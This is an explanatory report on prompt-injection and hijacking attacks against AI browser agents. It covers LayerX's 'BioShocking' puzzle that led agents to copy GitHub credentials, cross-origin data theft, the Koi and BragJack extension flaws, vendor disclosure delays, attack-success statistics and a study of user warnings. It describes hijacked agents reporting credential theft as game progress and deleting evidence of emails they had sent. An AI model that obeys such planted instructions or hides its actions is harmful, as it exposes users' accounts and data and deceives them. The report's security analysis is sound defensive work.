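LayerX, a browser security company, got agents to give away login credentials by having them play a game, an attack it named BioShocking. The user opens a malicious page containing a puzzle and asks the agent to solve it. The puzzle rewards wrong answers, so the agent concludes that the usual rules don't apply. The last step tells the agent to go to the user's work account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and copy what it finds there. The agent copies the credentials and hands them over to win the game.

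LayerX tried this attack on ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Claude's Chrome extension and three smaller browsers, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. All six leaked the credentials. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, the test used a harmless text file in a controlled environment, so no real secrets were exposed. The six products come from six different companies, and none of the agents treated the last step as a breach of its safety rules.

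Asking an agent to win a game on an unfamiliar page, unlike asking it for a summary, partly means asking it to do what the page says, but few people would think this extends to their employer's code. Someone watching could have seen the agent reach GitHub, but LayerX's screenshots show it reporting the theft as progress in the game, so its messages would not have alarmed anyone.

Dane Stuckey had already warned Atlas users about leaked credentials in the post that Willison quotes. The puzzle differs a little from the hidden instructions Stuckey described, because anyone could read it and it worked more like a confidence trick. It fits OpenAI's comparison between prompt injection and scams better than the resignation letter does.

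LayerX reported the attack to Perplexity on October 20, 2025, and to OpenAI and three smaller vendors (Fellou, Genspark and Sigma) on October 30, nine days after Atlas launched. It reported the attack to Anthropic on January 26, 2026. By the time LayerX published in June 2026, OpenAI had fixed the weakness, Anthropic had tried to fix it and failed, and Perplexity had closed the report without acting. The three smaller vendors had never replied. The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* concluded that most of the tested browsers might still be vulnerable.

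Users of most of these products therefore waited about eight months to hear of an attack that had been reported to their vendor. LayerX gives no date for OpenAI's fix, so Atlas users can't tell how long they were exposed.

Akamai, a large internet services company, is acquiring LayerX. LayerX sells protection for AI browsers, so it benefits if companies worry about these products. But vendors could adopt its main suggestion without buying anything. LayerX wants the agent to ask for confirmation before reading data in a logged-in account, and says a simple question about copying data from GitHub would have stopped the attack.

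### What the agents can read

How much an attacker gains from a hijack depends on what the agent can read and do, which varies widely between products. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), Roesner and Kohlbrenner, computer scientists at the University of Washington, compared seven products in late January and early February 2026. They tested whether the agents respect the same-origin policy, the rule that keeps one website from reading another's data.

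The researchers built test pages about the animals that an imaginary person called Alice likes. The main page says she likes cats. A frame inside it, which displays a page from a different origin as many advertisements do, says she likes horses. The researchers opened the main page and asked each agent which animals Alice likes. If the answer included horses, the agent had read across the boundary between the two origins.

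Atlas in agent mode, Claude for Chrome, Comet and Chrome with Gemini all did this. Brave's Leo, Firefox's AI Mode and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge did not, though Copilot freely read the user's other open tabs. Atlas and Claude also read passwords users had typed into a form, even though the screen showed only dots.

The researchers then demonstrated data theft on Atlas. When a user asks for a summary of a page, the agent includes text from the frame, then follows a planted instruction to enter the summary into a form on the page, which automatically submits it to the attacker. The attack also worked in reverse, with the frame stealing data from the page around it. This second version is more worrying because an advertisement on an email site could use it to steal the user's messages.

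The researchers found no working injection for the other three agents, Claude, Comet and Gemini. When they told each agent to do whatever a test page instructed, only Atlas complied. One of the others replied that its security protocols didn't allow it to follow instructions embedded in web content. Most of the other attack reports contain no such evidence in the vendors' favour, but it is weak because the researchers tried only simple injections and expect that a more sophisticated one could succeed.

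The researchers had set Claude to act without asking for approval, but in their demonstration it still asked the user before doing what the page said. Anthropic labels that setting "HIGH RISK" and tells the user that Claude "can take most actions on the internet now". Like OpenAI's Elevated Risk label, this warning appears when the user chooses the setting.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Perplexity also declined it, and Anthropic and Firefox hadn't responded by the time the study came out, according to the University of Washington's news release. Gifts from Microsoft helped fund the research, and Microsoft's Edge browser was among the more restricted products.

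OpenAI's reason is hard to reconcile with its warnings. The researchers argue that once an agent can read across origins, only its resistance to prompt injection protects the user's data. OpenAI in effect replied that they had not shown a real injection. Yet it had already told Atlas users that its safeguards would not stop every attack. If some injections succeed, it matters a great deal what the agent can reach when they do.

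The study also describes an attack that needs no injection. Several agents remember what they read on earlier pages and mix it together. When the researchers asked Comet about Alice near the end of their tests, it listed animals from many different pages. A phishing site could use this to plant a false phone number for the user's bank, which the agent might later give as the real one. The researchers didn't carry out such an attack, but most of the vendors' warnings wouldn't cover it, because they are about instructions and a false phone number doesn't instruct the agent to do anything.

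Users could read about these findings in April 2026. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* recommends that they avoid these products for now. The researchers' page for the general public, which has the same title, gives the milder advice to "proceed with caution". That page singles out Claude for Chrome because Claude can run its own code inside any web page. Kohlbrenner told the university's news office that browser agents "aren't ready for the public".

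According to the news release, there was no clear way to solve the problem without giving up some of what the browsers can do. Wang and colleagues have since added a mechanism that enforces the same-origin policy to BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an agent. They report that it stopped every violation in their own tests, and that the agent ran 2 to 6 percent slower but remained about as good at ordinary tasks. If these results hold outside their tests, vendors will find it harder to present reading across origins as an unavoidable consequence of having an agent.

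### An attack on an idle agent

In every attack described so far, the user had asked the agent for something. Koi Security, which sells tools for checking browser extensions, found a flaw in Claude's Chrome extension that only required the user to visit a web page. The page could then send Claude an instruction, and the extension treated it as if the user had typed it.

In Koi's demonstration, the attacker gained lasting access to the user's Gmail, Google Drive and contacts, and could also have sent email in the user's name. The page ran the attack from an invisible frame and could have used background tabs, so the user might have seen nothing.

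The attack Koi demonstrated was not a prompt injection as OpenAI uses the term, because Claude wasn't processing any content. Training a model to be suspicious of web pages doesn't help much if the message seems to come from the user. Anthropic's warnings mention data theft, which Koi demonstrated, but describe it as happening while Claude is working. A user who gave Claude only safe tasks on trusted sites would still have been vulnerable whenever they visited another site themselves.

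Koi reported the flaw on December 26, 2025. Anthropic confirmed it the next day and released a corrected extension on January 15, 2026. Part of the problem was in another company's software. That company fixed its part on February 19, which protected people who still had an older version of the extension. Koi praised Anthropic's security team for its speed.

The Hacker News (2026) reported the flaw in March, when people with the corrected extension had been safe from it for at least six weeks. The extension had more than three million users, according to Koi. For the first 20 days after the flaw was reported to Anthropic, the company knew of a serious danger to these users that they didn't know about. The delay in telling them seems reasonable in this case, because a warning would also have alerted attackers and the fix came quickly.

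### Attacks from other extensions

An extension is a small program, such as an ad blocker, that a user adds to a browser. Extensions can change web pages, but browsers limit what else they can do. In September 2026, the research company Forever Security showed that an extension could get around those limits by taking control of the AI built into the browser. The attack, which the researchers call BragJack, worked on Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome (The Hacker News, *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants*, 2026).

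Each of these products accepts commands from a trusted web page that belongs to the vendor. The researchers' extension altered that page and sent its own commands through it. The extension needed only two permissions, both common among extensions. The attack worked without the user asking the AI to do anything, and it needed at most one click.

On Chrome, the extension could read files on the user's computer and switch on the camera and microphone. On Comet, it could read files, see the browsing history and direct the agent. On the other three products, it could direct the agent but not read files.

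Vendors' warnings about hostile pages and emails would not have prepared anyone for this attack by a malicious extension. The advice to stay on trusted sites doesn't help either, since the attack runs through the vendor's own site. Malicious extensions were dangerous long before browsers had agents, and the attacker has to get the user to install one first. But the AI gave the extension powers that the browser had deliberately withheld, such as turning on the camera just by changing a web page.

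Google fixed the flaw in Chrome in early January 2026, and Forever Security published that part of the research in March. Microsoft fixed Edge on July 2, about eleven weeks before Forever Security published the rest. The findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude come from Forever Security's own account. It says all five vendors paid it rewards, ranging from $600 for Claude to $7,000 each for Chrome and Comet, which suggests they accepted the findings.

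In May 2026 LayerX reported that any other extension, even one with no special permissions, could give Claude in Chrome instructions and extract data through it. Anthropic replied that it knew about the flaw and would fix it in the next version. LayerX says that the fix was partial and that attackers could still exploit the flaw.

The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* reported in November 2026 that a malicious extension could abuse Claude's Dispatch feature to run code through Anthropic's desktop app. The attacker could also use the extension to approve the prompts that normally ask for the user's permission.

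### What the warnings covered and when users found out

The table shows whether each attack is a prompt injection, the class of attack that OpenAI and Anthropic warn about. For other vendors' products, a "yes" means only that the attack belongs to that class.

| Attack | Products | What the user had asked for | In the warned-of class? | From report to publication | State at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
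| Chaikin and Sahib, hidden comment | Comet | A summary of a page | Yes | 26 days | Fix incomplete |
| Chaikin and Sahib, faint text in an image | Comet | An answer about a screenshot | Yes | 20 days | No fix recorded |
| Chaikin and Sahib, visible text | Fellou | To open a page | Yes | 62 days | No fix recorded |
| LayerX, BioShocking | Six products | To solve a puzzle | Yes | About eight months; five for Claude | Fixed in Atlas only |
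| Roesner and Kohlbrenner, theft across origins | Atlas | A summary of a page | Yes | More than 60 days | OpenAI declined the report |
| SecurityWeek on PleaseFix | Atlas, Claude in Chrome | A newsletter sign-up; an email summary | Yes | About seven months | Unpatched |
| Koi Security, no-click flaw | Claude in Chrome | Nothing | No | Two to three months | Fixed |
| The Hacker News on BragJack | Five products | Nothing | No | Not stated | Fixed in Chrome and Edge |

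The warnings covered attacks that came through a page, an email or an image, and vendors failed to fix most of these. The warnings didn't cover attacks that exploited programming mistakes, but vendors could usually correct those mistakes. LayerX's May finding, which was only partly fixed, is an exception. This pattern supports OpenAI's statement that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

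A programming mistake does more damage when it gives an attacker control of an agent that can read the user's email. Vendors could reasonably say that they don't need to warn about such mistakes, because all software has them and nobody can list them in advance. But a user who knows only about hostile web pages will underestimate the risk, since anyone who takes control of the agent, by whatever route, can use everything it can reach.

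Even for the class of attacks they covered, the warnings were general. A warning that an agent might leak data is less specific than the news that researchers have a working attack that starts with an email summary and that the vendor has no fix for it. That news would help a person decide whether to connect their inbox this month. For attacks with a known report date, users learned such details between 20 days and about eight months after the report, usually from the researchers or the press.

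Researchers have a good reason to wait before publishing, because publishing early would give attackers the method. The delay gave Anthropic time to protect users of the Claude extension. In the BioShocking case, three vendors never answered, and their customers spent eight months using products with a weakness the vendors showed no sign of fixing. A vendor can warn people without revealing the method, for example by advising them to disconnect their email until further notice. The researchers' published timelines don't record any vendor doing this.

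In January 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, a study of weaknesses in several of these browsers, including ways to plant false information in a user's chat history and to send private data to an attacker. The study also warns that many of them run on versions of Chromium, the software underneath Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security fixes. It doesn't name the products because the vendors declined to take part in a coordinated vulnerability disclosure, so some users still can't find out whether their browser is affected.

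## Can anyone say how likely an attack is to succeed?

Researchers have demonstrated that a hijack is possible, but someone deciding whether to connect their inbox also needs to know roughly how likely one is. The closest figure vendors publish is an attack success rate. Anthropic's rates for its browser agent, with safeguards on, have fallen from 11.2 percent to zero in about a year. But each rate is the share of attacks that worked in a test Anthropic designed, and in most of these tests the agent was certain to encounter an attack. The rates don't measure how often real users encounter attacks, and no vendor publishes that figure.

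### From 11.2 percent to zero

In Anthropic's tests for the August 2025 pilot of Claude for Chrome, attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2 percent of the time with them. The tests used 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a different test, in which the attacker was a program that tried and combined many techniques known to work, with 100 attempts in each test environment. Attacks on a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded 8.0 percent of the time without safeguards and 1.4 percent of the time with improved safeguards. Anthropic also tested an older model, Sonnet 4, with the safeguards from the pilot. Those safeguards had halved the success rate in August, but against this attacker they reduced it only from 13.8 to 10.7 percent. Anthropic wrote that a rate of 1 percent "still represents meaningful risk".

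The 2026 figures are harder to follow. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, quotes Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.6 as reporting that attacks succeeded in 1.29 percent of scenarios, compared with 49.36 percent for Sonnet 4.5. In May, Anthropic published results from 129 scenarios, each a web environment containing an attack by professional red-teamers (people who attack a product to find its weaknesses). According to VentureBeat, the attackers hijacked Sonnet 4.6 in 50.7 percent of attempts with safeguards off. The attacks had changed, and perhaps the safeguards had too. Someone who had seen only the first figure would have thought Sonnet 4.6 was almost immune.

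Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than Sonnet 4.6 in the May test, at 31.5 percent. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported a big improvement. Attacks succeeded in 3.70 percent of attempts with safeguards off and in none with auto mode on. Auto mode scans incoming content for planted instructions and separately checks each action before Claude takes it, so an attack has to get past both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports similar rates of 2.64 percent without safeguards and zero with auto mode.

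| Published | Model | Test | Safeguards off | Safeguards on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude for Chrome pilot | 123 cases, 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% | Anthropic |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% | Anthropic |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 31.5% | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 31.5% | 0.08% | Anthropic |
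| July 2026 | Opus 5 | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 3.70% | 0% | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 2.64% | 0% | Anthropic |

The 2026 rates in the table are shares of attempts, measured with the model reasoning in writing before it acts, a setting Anthropic calls "thinking".

### Why Opus 4.8 has three rates

A user who looks up Opus 4.8 can find an attack success rate of 31.5 percent, 0.5 percent or, on Anthropic's help page, "less than 0.08%". With ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios, or 1,290 in total, those rates correspond to about 406 successful attacks, six or seven, and one. One success in 1,290 is 0.0775 percent, which the system card rounds to 0.08 percent and the help page gives as less than 0.08 percent.

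The 31.5 percent is for the model with safeguards off. Anthropic says no user of Claude Cowork, the product that now runs the Chrome extension's side panel on several plans, gets that configuration. The 0.5 percent is from Opus 4.8's May system card and is for the model with safeguards on. The 0.08 percent is from the July system card for Opus 5, which also gives results for Opus 4.8 with auto mode on. The most likely explanation for the drop is that auto mode caught five or six attacks that the safeguards in the May test had missed.

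With thinking turned off, the number of successful attacks rose instead, from none in May, according to VentureBeat, to one in the July card. These counts are too small to estimate the success rate precisely. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, one success would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.43 percent. The real uncertainty is larger because each scenario accounts for ten of the attempts.

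### What a rate depends on

A success rate per attempt can make an agent look safer than it would be against a persistent attacker. Against Opus 4.8 without safeguards, 31.5 percent of attempts succeeded, but at least one of ten attempts worked in 81 of the 129 scenarios, or 63 percent. The gap was larger for an earlier model, Opus 4.6, in tests where it operated a graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, while at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. An attacker can send someone ten emails, so the success rate over several attempts is often the relevant one.

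The skill of the attacker matters even more. Gray Swan, a security company, makes an automated attacker called Shade, which Anthropic uses to test Claude on coding tasks. In July 2026 Shade succeeded in 0.56 percent of attempts against Opus 5, across 40 scenarios. In September Anthropic gave the figure as 2.68 percent, probably because the new figure included requests that Anthropic's misuse filters had passed to the older Opus 4.8. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. This version succeeded in 90.93 percent of attempts on the same scenarios, and in 18.21 percent with Anthropic's injection scanner switched on.

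Anthropic calls this a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to do so well. Shade had practised on the same scenarios used in the test, while a real attacker doesn't know how the target has set up the agent and risks detection with each new attempt. The test also used coding tasks. Still, the low July figure depended heavily on the attacker, and a user can't know which version of Shade a real attacker would resemble.

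Anthropic has published no browser test result for a comparable attacker. In the July card, Anthropic called the browser test adaptive, meaning that attackers change their attacks in response to the defences. The test in the September card was weaker, because red-teamers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, an older model, and Anthropic then replayed them against newer models. Fable 5.1's zero therefore means that none of the replayed attacks got past the model and auto mode together. An attacker who practised on Fable 5.1 might do better. In the same card, Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security".

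Even for attacks like those tested, zero successes in 1,100 attempts are consistent with a true success rate as high as 0.33 percent. That limit comes from the usual 95 percent confidence calculation, which again treats attempts as independent.

The result also depends on which model answers. Fable 5.1 has filters for requests involving hacking or biology, and when one is triggered, an older model takes over. This happened in about 16 percent of attempts in the browser test. Those attempts produced 21 of the 29 successful attacks, all but one of them against Opus 4.8. The filters are meant to stop people from misusing Claude, but they seem to have made it easier for outsiders to hijack. Auto mode stopped all 29 attacks, but it missed one on the previous model, Fable 5, which also came after a switch to Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found them all in low-severity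 scenarios.

VentureBeat points out that developers who build on Claude through Anthropic's programming interface get the model without the safeguards in Anthropic's own products. A user who sees that another company's browser agent runs on Claude might wrongly assume that Anthropic's lowest attack success rate applies to it.

Academic results vary just as widely. Saban wrote attacks by hand from descriptions in published papers and tested them against Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on mock websites. None of the 140 attacks on multi-step tasks worked. A cheap automated attacker, allowed five tries at each combination of task and attack, also failed. But when Saban planted instructions in files that coding agents read, one method worked on Sonnet 4.6 in all 40 attempts. Saban thinks developers trained these models heavily against browser attacks in particular, and that automated attackers succeed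 by finding wording no person would write. Several papers that report high success rates never released that wording, and some tested models that are no longer available, so other researchers can't repeat the results.

Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, planted attacks in copies of 1,091 real web pages, including their advertisements and other third-party content. The attacks succeeded 73.1 percent of the time against a conventional planner, the part of an agent that decides which actions to take. Iqbal tested a research system, not a commercial product with safeguards, which probably explains part of the difference from Saban's result of zero. The pages and attacks were also different. Someone could quote either number as the attack success rate for browser agents in 2026.

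### What other vendors publish

Few other vendors give users figures they can compare with Anthropic's for browser agents. In December 2025, OpenAI described its automated attacker in detail and wrote that the attacker could steer an agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps, but didn't say how often the attacks succeeded.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, includes a robustness score for prompt injection, where higher is better. According to VentureBeat, the score covers only connectors, which link ChatGPT to other services, and only attacks that OpenAI already knew about. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, the share that succeeded rose from 0.2 to 3.7 percent, though OpenAI did not present the change as a step backwards. VentureBeat rightly warns against comparing 0.963 with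 Anthropic's 31.5 percent, since the tests had almost nothing in common.

VentureBeat found that Google claimed stronger resistance to prompt injection for Gemini 3 but gave no number. VentureBeat's comparison doesn't include Microsoft or Perplexity. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes some of Microsoft's defences, such as spotlighting, which isolates untrusted input from the rest of what the model reads. Users can't work out how often a defence fails just from knowing that it exists.

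Some attack success rates for OpenAI's and Google's models come from Anthropic. Its system cards include results from a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, a US government centre and several AI developers. The benchmark covers coding, using software tools and operating a computer screen. In the July card, a single attack succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1 percent of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0 percent of the time. For its own Opus 5, Anthropic reports 0.2 and 2.0 percent. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this comparison, but the involvement of Gray Swan and the public institutes makes it more credible than a purely internal test.

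By September, Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks, and Opus 5's published rate over 15 attempts had risen from 2.0 to 4.8 percent in less than six weeks. Anthropic also let its misuse filters switch models this time, but it reports that this did not weaken the models on this benchmark, so the new attacks are probably the main reason for the increase.

### How small rates add up

A rate below 1 percent sounds negligible, but an agent may meet more than one attack. Suppose that it meets *n* attacks, that each succeeds with probability *p*, and that the outcomes are independent, so the result of one attack doesn't affect the next. Each attack fails with probability 1 − *p*. All of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one hijack is

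1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attack has a 0.5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. If each has a 0.08 percent chance, the result is about 8 percent. The table applies the same formula to four of Anthropic's published attack success rates, all measured with safeguards on.

| Chance that one attack succeeds | At least one hijack in 10 attacks | In 100 attacks | In 1,000 attacks |
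|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2% (pilot, August 2025) | 70% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1.4% (Opus 4.5) | 13% | 76% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% (Opus 4.8, May 2026) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.08% (Opus 4.8, July 2026) | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |

If each attack has a 0.5 percent chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one hijack passes 50 percent after 139 attacks. At 0.08 percent, it takes 867 attacks. Fable 5.1's measured rate of zero would imply no chance of a hijack after any number of attacks, but Anthropic tells users that the risk is not zero. If the true rate were 0.33 percent, the highest consistent with the test results, the chance of a hijack over 100 attacks would be about 28 percent.

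### Why a user can't use the formula

To work out their own risk, users would need to know *n*, the number of attacks their agent will meet, which is different from the number of pages it visits. Most pages contain no attack, although many contain material from people who could plant one. Iqbal cites research showing that 92 percent of web pages include third-party content, and that the median site among the thousand most popular includes content from 66 third parties. Someone who reads a few news sites a week might meet no attacks in a year, while a finance director whose email address is public might attract several from one determined person. Anthropic's tests don't help users estimate *n*, because Anthropic picked scenarios in which the model always encounters the attack.

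The evidence from the live web is thin. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that attackers had not yet adopted prompt injection in significant numbers. A year later, Iqbal reports that injections aimed at agents do appear on live websites, but this doesn't tell us how many any given user will encounter. Some of these planted instructions may be pranks or experiments, and they may never have worked on any agent. Successful attacks may also have gone unnoticed.

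The value of *p* also varies from attack to attack, and real results can differ widely from the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5, in which one strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed 38 percent of the time, and at least one of 100 would succeed 99 percent of the time. Gray Swan measured 33.6 and 63 percent. Presumably some situations are easy to attack and others resist however often the attacker tries. Anthropic's test of Opus 4.8 without safeguards shows the same pattern. Ten independent attempts should have broken about 98 percent of the scenarios, but ten actual attempts broke 63 percent.

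The formula overstated the danger in those tests, but it could easily understate the danger from a real attacker, who can subscribe to the same product, practise on their own account and send out only the attacks that work. Those attacks could succeed far more often than the average attack in a vendor's test. The attacker still won't know the victim's exact set-up, as Anthropic points out, but many people use the product with its default settings and ask it to do the same few things, such as summarising their email.

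Attack outcomes are also not independent between users. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. Suppose a vendor's average attack success rate is 0.1 percent. This could mean that every attack has a one in a thousand chance against each user, so a mass email would hijack about one agent in a thousand. It could also mean that 999 attacks in a thousand work on no one and the other works on everyone until the vendor notices. In the second case, a user's safety depends mostly on how quickly the vendor reacts.

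An attack success rate can also go out of date even if the product doesn't change, because attackers keep adapting. Products change quickly, too. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and replaced it ten weeks later (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Newer models aren't always harder to hijack. With safeguards off, attackers succeeded in 5.9 percent of attempts against Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 29.7 percent against the later Mythos 5.

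### Do falling rates settle the matter?

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes roughly the view that all this matters less as attack success rates approach zero, though it adds that the zero depends on auto mode. In the July card, the rates with safeguards off were 31.5 percent for Opus 4.8, 3.70 percent for Opus 5 and 0.93 percent for the smaller Sonnet 5. All three were tested on the same 129 scenarios, so a changed test can't explain the improvement. Attacks that worked well in the spring had mostly stopped working by the summer, and anyone using the current product is safer from them than the pilot users were. But the results don't show how the product would do against an attacker with a new idea. In the coding tests, a better attacker raised the rate for Opus 5 from under 3 percent to over 90, which is a reason for caution about the browser results.

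People accept many risks without knowing the exact odds. Homeowners can't calculate their own chance of a burglary next year, but they can find out whether burglaries are common in their area and what they usually cost, because police forces and insurers have counted them for decades. Burglars, like hackers, choose their targets and adapt to locks, so rough odds are possible even when a risk depends on hostile people. Browser agents don't yet have a comparable count of attacks from which to estimate those odds.

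Vendors could supply some of the missing data. Anthropic already scans the untrusted content that Claude reads for planted instructions, so it could publish how many it finds per million pages and how many hijacks it has confirmed. The scanner would miss some attacks and raise false alarms, and the totals would go out of date. But even a crude figure, such as one suspected attack per 100,000 pages, would help a user estimate *n*, the number of attacks they encounter, more than any attack success rate does.

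### Whether the warnings kept up

Anthropic's warnings have only loosely followed its measured attack success rates. In November 2026 its help page still gave the figure for Opus 4.8, although two newer system cards reported zero for newer models. The page therefore overstates the measured risk for those models, which is better than understating it. It also still warns that new attacks may get past Anthropic's tests, which was true when the measured rate was 11.2 percent and remains true at 0.08 percent.

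Anthropic doesn't explain on the page what the 0.08 percent figure measures. Readers could mistake it for the chance of a hijack per task, per day or per user. Anthropic also doesn't mention there that the figure comes from tests with auto mode on. The same page tells users who want to review every action to switch to "Manually approve". The browser tests in the July and September cards compare auto mode only with a setup that has no safeguards, so users who follow this advice have no published rate for the mode they switch to.

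OpenAI's one published score, which covers connectors, got worse in April 2026. Over the following months, most of the warnings on its help pages became shorter and vaguer. There is no sign that one change caused the other, and the score doesn't measure the browser agent. OpenAI may have internal results that justify a milder warning, but users can't check them.

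## Do users notice and understand security warnings about agents?

Better figures would help only users who notice a warning and understand it as the vendor intended. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice warnings. They secretly compromised AI agents, had 303 people work with them, and compared three ways of warning those people.

### Nine compromised agents

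The participants came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for paid studies. Nearly nine in ten had a university degree, about four in ten worked in IT or another technical job, and most used AI tools daily or often. Before starting, 76 percent said they often checked an AI's work, and 75 percent felt confident that they could spot its problems.

Each person spent about 40 minutes on three of nine tasks, such as picking the best candidate from a set of CVs. The researchers had rigged every task. In the cover-letter task, white text in a job advertisement instructed the agent to spell "University" as "Universität". In the hiring task, an invisible layer in one CV exaggerated the candidate's qualifications. In a medical task, hidden text led the agent to report a dangerously high score on a patient's depression questionnaire. The email task most resembles the attacks on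 browser agents. In it, a message instructed the agent to collect personal information from other emails, send it to the attacker, and delete both the message and its own reply.

The researchers built their own agents on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rather than using commercial browser agents, and they made up the inboxes and documents. In tests beforehand, the attacks worked 98.9 percent of the time, far more often than Anthropic reports for its current products. That high rate suits the experiment, which measures how people respond after their agent is hijacked rather than how often hijacking happens.

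Each participant got one of three warnings. The disclaimer appeared once, at the start, like a cookie notice. The reminder was a small icon with a line of text beside every response from the agent. The alert was a dialog box that appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, and participants had to acknowledge it before continuing.

For each task, the researchers asked whether the participant had noticed anything "unusual or questionable". They counted both "Yes" and "Unsure" as suspicion. They counted an identification as correct only if the participant also described how the attack worked.

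### What participants noticed

Only 24 percent of the people who got the disclaimer noticed it. One participant hadn't seen any risk alerts because they were "more focused on solving problems". Everyone in this group had the disclaimer on the screen, whereas vendors mostly put their warnings in launch posts and on help pages, which users can skip. Probably fewer than 24 percent of users notice a warning on a help page.

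Participants with the disclaimer reported suspicion in 8.6 percent of cases and correctly identified the attack in 2.7 percent. With the reminder, they reported suspicion in 20.0 percent of cases. With the alert, a dialog box that interrupted them over suspicious output, they reported suspicion in 25.0 percent and correctly identified the attack in 17.2 percent. Even with the alert, participants said in three out of four cases that they had noticed nothing unusual.

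Across all three groups, participants noticed the attack in 14.1 percent of tasks, and 85 of the 303 people noticed at least one. According to the paper's abstract, only 8.6 percent of participants perceived the attacks, but that figure is for the disclaimer alone.

Li and colleagues also report two different sets of group sizes. They write that random assignment produced balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but in their results the groups have 183, 60 and 60. The published percentages fit the unequal groups, at three tasks per person: 8.6 percent is 47 of 549 tasks, 20.0 percent is 36 of 180, and 25.0 percent is 45 of 180. Li and colleagues don't explain how random assignment could make one group three times as large as the others. If they recruited part of the disclaimer group separately, the groups may have differed in more than the warning. The difference between the disclaimer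 and the alert is too large to attribute to chance, but the difference between the reminder and the alert, nine tasks out of 180, could be due to chance.

Every participant in the experiment was given a warning, so the results can't show whether the disclaimer helped. No participant used a benign agent either, so some of the extra suspicion under the alert could be nervousness, especially since "Unsure" answers counted as suspicion. The rise in correct identifications is better evidence that the alert helped, because a nervous person who had noticed nothing would struggle to describe the attack.

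### Easy checks and hard ones

The alert helped much more in some tasks than in others. The table lists the four tasks for which Li and colleagues discuss the difference. In the web search task, a planted instruction made the agent switch off its search tool and invent its citations. In the travel task, the attacker had tampered with the description of a ride-hailing tool, so the agent added $10 to a competitor's fare.

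| Task | What would have revealed the attack | Suspicion with the disclaimer | Suspicion with the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Looking up a citation | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter | Reading the letter for odd wording | 6.3% | 40% |
| Travel | Finding the competitor's real fare | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | Discovering a reply the agent had sent and deleted | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. An interruption makes people look again, and many of them find the problem if it is visible on the page, like an odd spelling. But to compare fares, they have to leave the agent and look up the price elsewhere, and most participants didn't do this. The researchers conclude that a good warning should interrupt people and also make it easy for them to check.

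That explanation fits the travel task well but the email task less well, because the agent had deleted the evidence in the email task. A participant could have read every remaining message carefully and found nothing wrong. The groups were also small. If the 60 people with the alert were spread evenly across the tasks, about 20 did each one, so 15 percent is three people and 50 percent is ten. The rise from 9.3 to 15 percent in the email task could easily be chance.

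Most demonstrated attacks on browser agents resemble the email task more than the cover letter. For example, when Comet posted a user's login code on Reddit, the damage did not show in the summary the user had asked for.

People also find this kind of supervision hard when nobody is attacking them. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes defective with no outward sign. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that produced no evidence either way, and some saw evidence of the defect but misread it. So telling users to check the agent's work may make them more confident in it without making them better at finding defects.

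### Technical experts did no better

IT professionals noticed slightly fewer attacks than other participants under every warning. The rates were 6.8 versus 9.6 percent with the disclaimer, 18.4 versus 21.5 percent with the reminder, and 22.2 versus 26.5 percent with the alert. In one programming task, the agent recommended a malicious software package whose name closely resembled that of a legitimate one. None of the professionals noticed, compared with 8.1 percent of the others.

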